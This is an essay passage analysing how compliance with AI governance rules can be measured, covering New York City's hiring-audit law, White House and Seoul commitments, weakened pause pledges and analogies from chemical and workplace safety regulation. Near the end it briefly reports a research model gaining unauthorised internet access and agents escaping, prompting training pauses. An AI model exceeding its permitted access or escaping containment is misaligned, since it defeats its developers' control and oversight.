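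For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, to see what a determined job seeker could find. Eighteen employers (about 5 percent) had posted an audit, and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice.

The researchers could not tell how many of the 95 percent of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one be covered, and each employer decides for itself whether it is. An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool. It might also have sent its notices by email, put its audit on a page the students never reached, or hidden a bad result. The researchers call this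 "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law.

The researchers knew C but not N, as defined above. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in the city at the time, and 14 of these had posted audits. The share of employers using covered tools that had posted an audit would be about 5 percent if all 267 used such tools, but 50 percent if only 28 did. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

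*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of hours of searching had turned up 116 audits by November 2024. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent used software to track applicants. The gap suggests that many covered tools went unaudited, but the law does not cover all tracking software. The city kept no public repository of audits, and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

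The audits that employers did publish looked surprisingly good. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a tool may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the *Null Compliance* sample fell below 80 percent. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market would fail this test. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

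Those clients may have had a sound financial reason. An employer that ignored the city risked at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published audit with a bad ratio could help the plaintiff in a much larger discrimination case. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly argues that AI developers may rationally break a rule on disclosing training data if obeying it would expose them to copyright or privacy claims. A disclosure rule can therefore fail because complying costs more than the penalty for ignoring it.

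In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the agency detected about 6 percent of them.

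The 17 problems cannot be turned into a violation rate either, because one company can have several. The sample was also unusually favourable. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that other researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits. The review therefore left out employers that had posted nothing, which are likely to have the worst breaches.

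Complaints were an even poorer measure. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have seen little evidence whether or not employers were complying, because its reviews missed most of the potential problems and few test calls got through. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

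The law had some effect that a count of posted audits cannot show. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. A student looking for audits would have found none on these employers' websites and could not have told them apart from employers that ignored the law.

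### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House are easier to study because everyone knows who they are. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words. They scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on each indicator, based only on what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 percent. They disagreed on the rest largely because the commitments were vague and the companies' documents varied in detail.

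OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored 13 percent. The average was 53 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but 17 fits the scores of the individual companies.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence for any of the indicators. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and describing them in detail could help a thief. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own.

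High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking and other ways of labelling AI-generated content was 92 percent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly passed because the promise did not apply to them. The companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but this reporting also helps sell the models.

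The scores do not measure whether the commitments changed what any company did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or it may have attracted companies that already had large safety teams.

### Scores on the Seoul commitments

At and after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish a safety framework. Outsiders can easily see a breach because the framework would be missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published one. The other eight include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out.

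| Promise or duty | Parties bound | Evidence of compliance | Possible compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a bias audit (Local Law 144, 2023 sample) | Unknown, at most 391 | 18 employers | About 5% to 100% |
| Protect model weights (White House, end of 2024) | 16 | 17% of indicators on average | 17% to 100% |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, late 2025) | 20 | 12 companies | 60% |

Compliance can be measured with a single figure only for the promise to publish a framework, because we know who made the promise and a missing document is itself the breach. By July 2026, little had changed among the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered seven Seoul signatories and found that two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, still had not published a framework.

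A company that publishes a framework may promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. However, the study assessed only what companies had written, so a careless company could score well by writing a good framework.

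The grades in the *AI Safety Index* are harder to interpret. Its expert panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. xAI received a D with a published framework, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D− without one. The Future of Life Institute says the two Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations. That makes the grade a poor measure of whether a company kept its promise, though it may be a fair way to judge how safe the company is.

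There is much less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to scarce public information and a lack of standardised external audits. The *AI Safety Index* lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but its source is Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by weakening it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation of a revision would have learned of each important change. For 64 percent of the changes, the explanation did not identify which commitment had changed and in what direction. For 30 percent, it did not even mention the general type of commitment.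 Companies failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment but only 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

These figures depend on many judgements about what counts as an important change. A Claude model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. Repeated runs of the model mostly agreed, but they could all share a bias. Even so, the direction of the changes fits the *AI Safety Index*, which used other methods and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

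Anthropic deleted its promise to pause in February 2026. If it is scored only against the current text, failing to pause no longer counts as a violation, and its compliance might even seem to have improved. Anyone who scores companies every year should therefore score them twice, once against the current text and once against the text in force when they first made the promise.

### Evidence from chemical plants and factory inspections

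Other industries are older than AI, so researchers can compare companies that faced some enforcement with companies that faced none. The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt the programme's codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they complied, and the programme had no explicit penalties.

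King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. Members tended to be dirtier for their size and line of business to begin with, and after the programme started, they reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did.

One explanation is that membership improved polluters' reputations without requiring them to improve their conduct. But King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, and members may have had plants that were harder to clean up, so their result does not prove that Responsible Care made pollution worse. It still shows why nobody should credit the Frontier Model Forum with its members' high scores, or treat membership of any such body as evidence of good conduct, without knowing how the members behaved before they joined.

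California's workplace safety regulator chose workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which created something close to an experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent and injury costs fell 26 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put companies out of business.

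Because inspections were assigned at random, this study provides much stronger evidence than a comparison of volunteers with everyone else. But the uninspected workplaces still had to obey the law and could expect an inspection some day, so the study measures the effect of one more inspection rather than the effect of having a regulator. Inspectors can also point out hazards that a manager had not noticed, so some of the improvement may have come from that advice and not from fear of a fine.

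There are too few frontier developers for a trial with 409 on each side. A regulator or industry body could instead pick individual releases at random and have an auditor check whether the promised safeguards were on. This would give an unbiased estimate of how often developers break their promises. If an auditor checked 20 releases out of several hundred and found five breaches, the true rate would probably be between 11 and 47 percent. That range is wide, but the estimate would not depend on which breaches became public.

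### Restraint that nobody compelled

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both showed restraint that no law or court required. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, Axios reported. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

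OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

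These decisions count against the view that developers hold back only when forced to. They also went further than the companies had promised. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. In the autumn, each stopped some of its own work without waiting for rivals to do the same.

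*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. The estimate does not measure the cost to Anthropic, which could lose weeks of sales from a late model even if dangerous capabilities were postponed by only days. OpenAI's sacrifice over GPT-6.1 Astra was probably modest, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

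It is also impossible to calculate a rate from these cases, because the public knows only about those that companies announced or journalists uncovered, and nobody outside the companies knows how often executives considered a delay and decided against it. OpenAI had particular reasons for caution after the attack on Hugging Face, with state attorneys general investigating it and a stock market listing ahead. Another escape by its agents could have harmed it far more than an 11-day pause, so it may have paused out of self-interest.

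That would not make the pauses meaningless, since self-enforcing rules also depend on self-interest. But the longest was planned to last weeks, so they provide little evidence that a developer would give up a year's lead. Most also provide no evidence about compliance, because the companies had not promised in advance to pause. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to being an exception, because OpenAI applied an existing standard of its own to a model that was almost ready to sell.

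### Do parties break rules because they can't keep them or because they don't want to?

Scholars of international law had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) observed that governments keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time. They argued that governments usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to carry it out, or the change takes longer than the negotiators expected, and seldom because they calculated that cheating would benefit them. On this view, punishing offenders is expensive and rarely addresses the cause, so it is better to clarify the rules, make everyone's conduct visible and help those who are struggling.

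The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high, but argued that governments mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, and that such treaties need little enforcement. The need for enforcement depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it changes what its members would otherwise do. Members gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so a larger penalty is needed to prevent it. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore gives no reason to expect that a deep one would hold without penalties.

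Both sides can explain a high compliance rate, so the rate alone cannot settle the argument. It helps to look at how compliance changes when a rule becomes clearer or harder to keep. If Chayes and Chayes are right, clearer wording and practical help should raise compliance even without penalties. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, companies should keep easy promises and abandon them as they become harder to keep. The evidence from the AI cases is mixed.

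Both accounts of noncompliance fit Local Law 144, but for different employers. The law's definition of a hiring tool is hard to apply, so an employer could honestly conclude that it was exempt. Ambiguity cannot explain why other employers paid for an audit and then didn't publish it, since they knew enough about the law to hire an auditor. The city agency cited limited resources, which partly explains its weak enforcement, but the Comptroller found that it had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

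The high scores on the White House commitments seem to support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, because companies did best on things they already had commercial reasons to do, such as describing their models' capabilities. The low scores on weight security don't yet fit either theory, because both theories explain breaches and Wang and colleagues found only that evidence of compliance was missing.

**The Seoul commitments** are harder for both sides to explain. Publishing a document takes little effort, so on a simple reading of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom nearly every company should have done it. Chayes and Chayes would look for incapacity or ambiguity, but a company able to train a leading AI model can surely write a policy, and smaller signatories such as Cohere and Naver did. The incentive condition explains the missing frameworks better, since a company has reason to avoid even a little work if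 breaking the promise has no consequences. The low scores of the published frameworks support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom more directly, because a vague framework is easy to follow.

The pledges to pause are the strongest evidence for Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument. They were the deepest promises in the frameworks, and four leading developers weakened or dropped them as the capabilities the pledges covered came closer. Chayes and Chayes could fairly answer that parties to a long agreement have to revise it when circumstances change, and that Anthropic did so openly. But Anthropic's chief scientist cited competition, which is a reason the promise had become more burdensome to keep.

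The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to fit Chayes and Chayes's account, since OpenAI called its own clause ambiguous. But a government that signs a treaty has to accept wording negotiated with many others, while OpenAI wrote its clause alone. When a company writes an unclear rule and benefits from the ambiguity, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it misread the rule honestly or for its own convenience. xAI's numerical honesty threshold leaves less room for doubt.

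The pauses of autumn 2026 are the best support for Chayes and Chayes, because the companies gave something up without a rule or a penalty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could reply that the sacrifice was small, and so far they would be right. They would find it much harder to explain a company delaying for six months while a rival kept training.

The next test will come when the deadlines in the 2026 White House accord pass. If all six companies hire an auditor by 31 December, as seems likely, their compliance rate will be 100 percent, even if no safeguard has improved. It would be more informative to see what a company does after its auditor reports that a safeguard has failed and that repairing it would delay a release.
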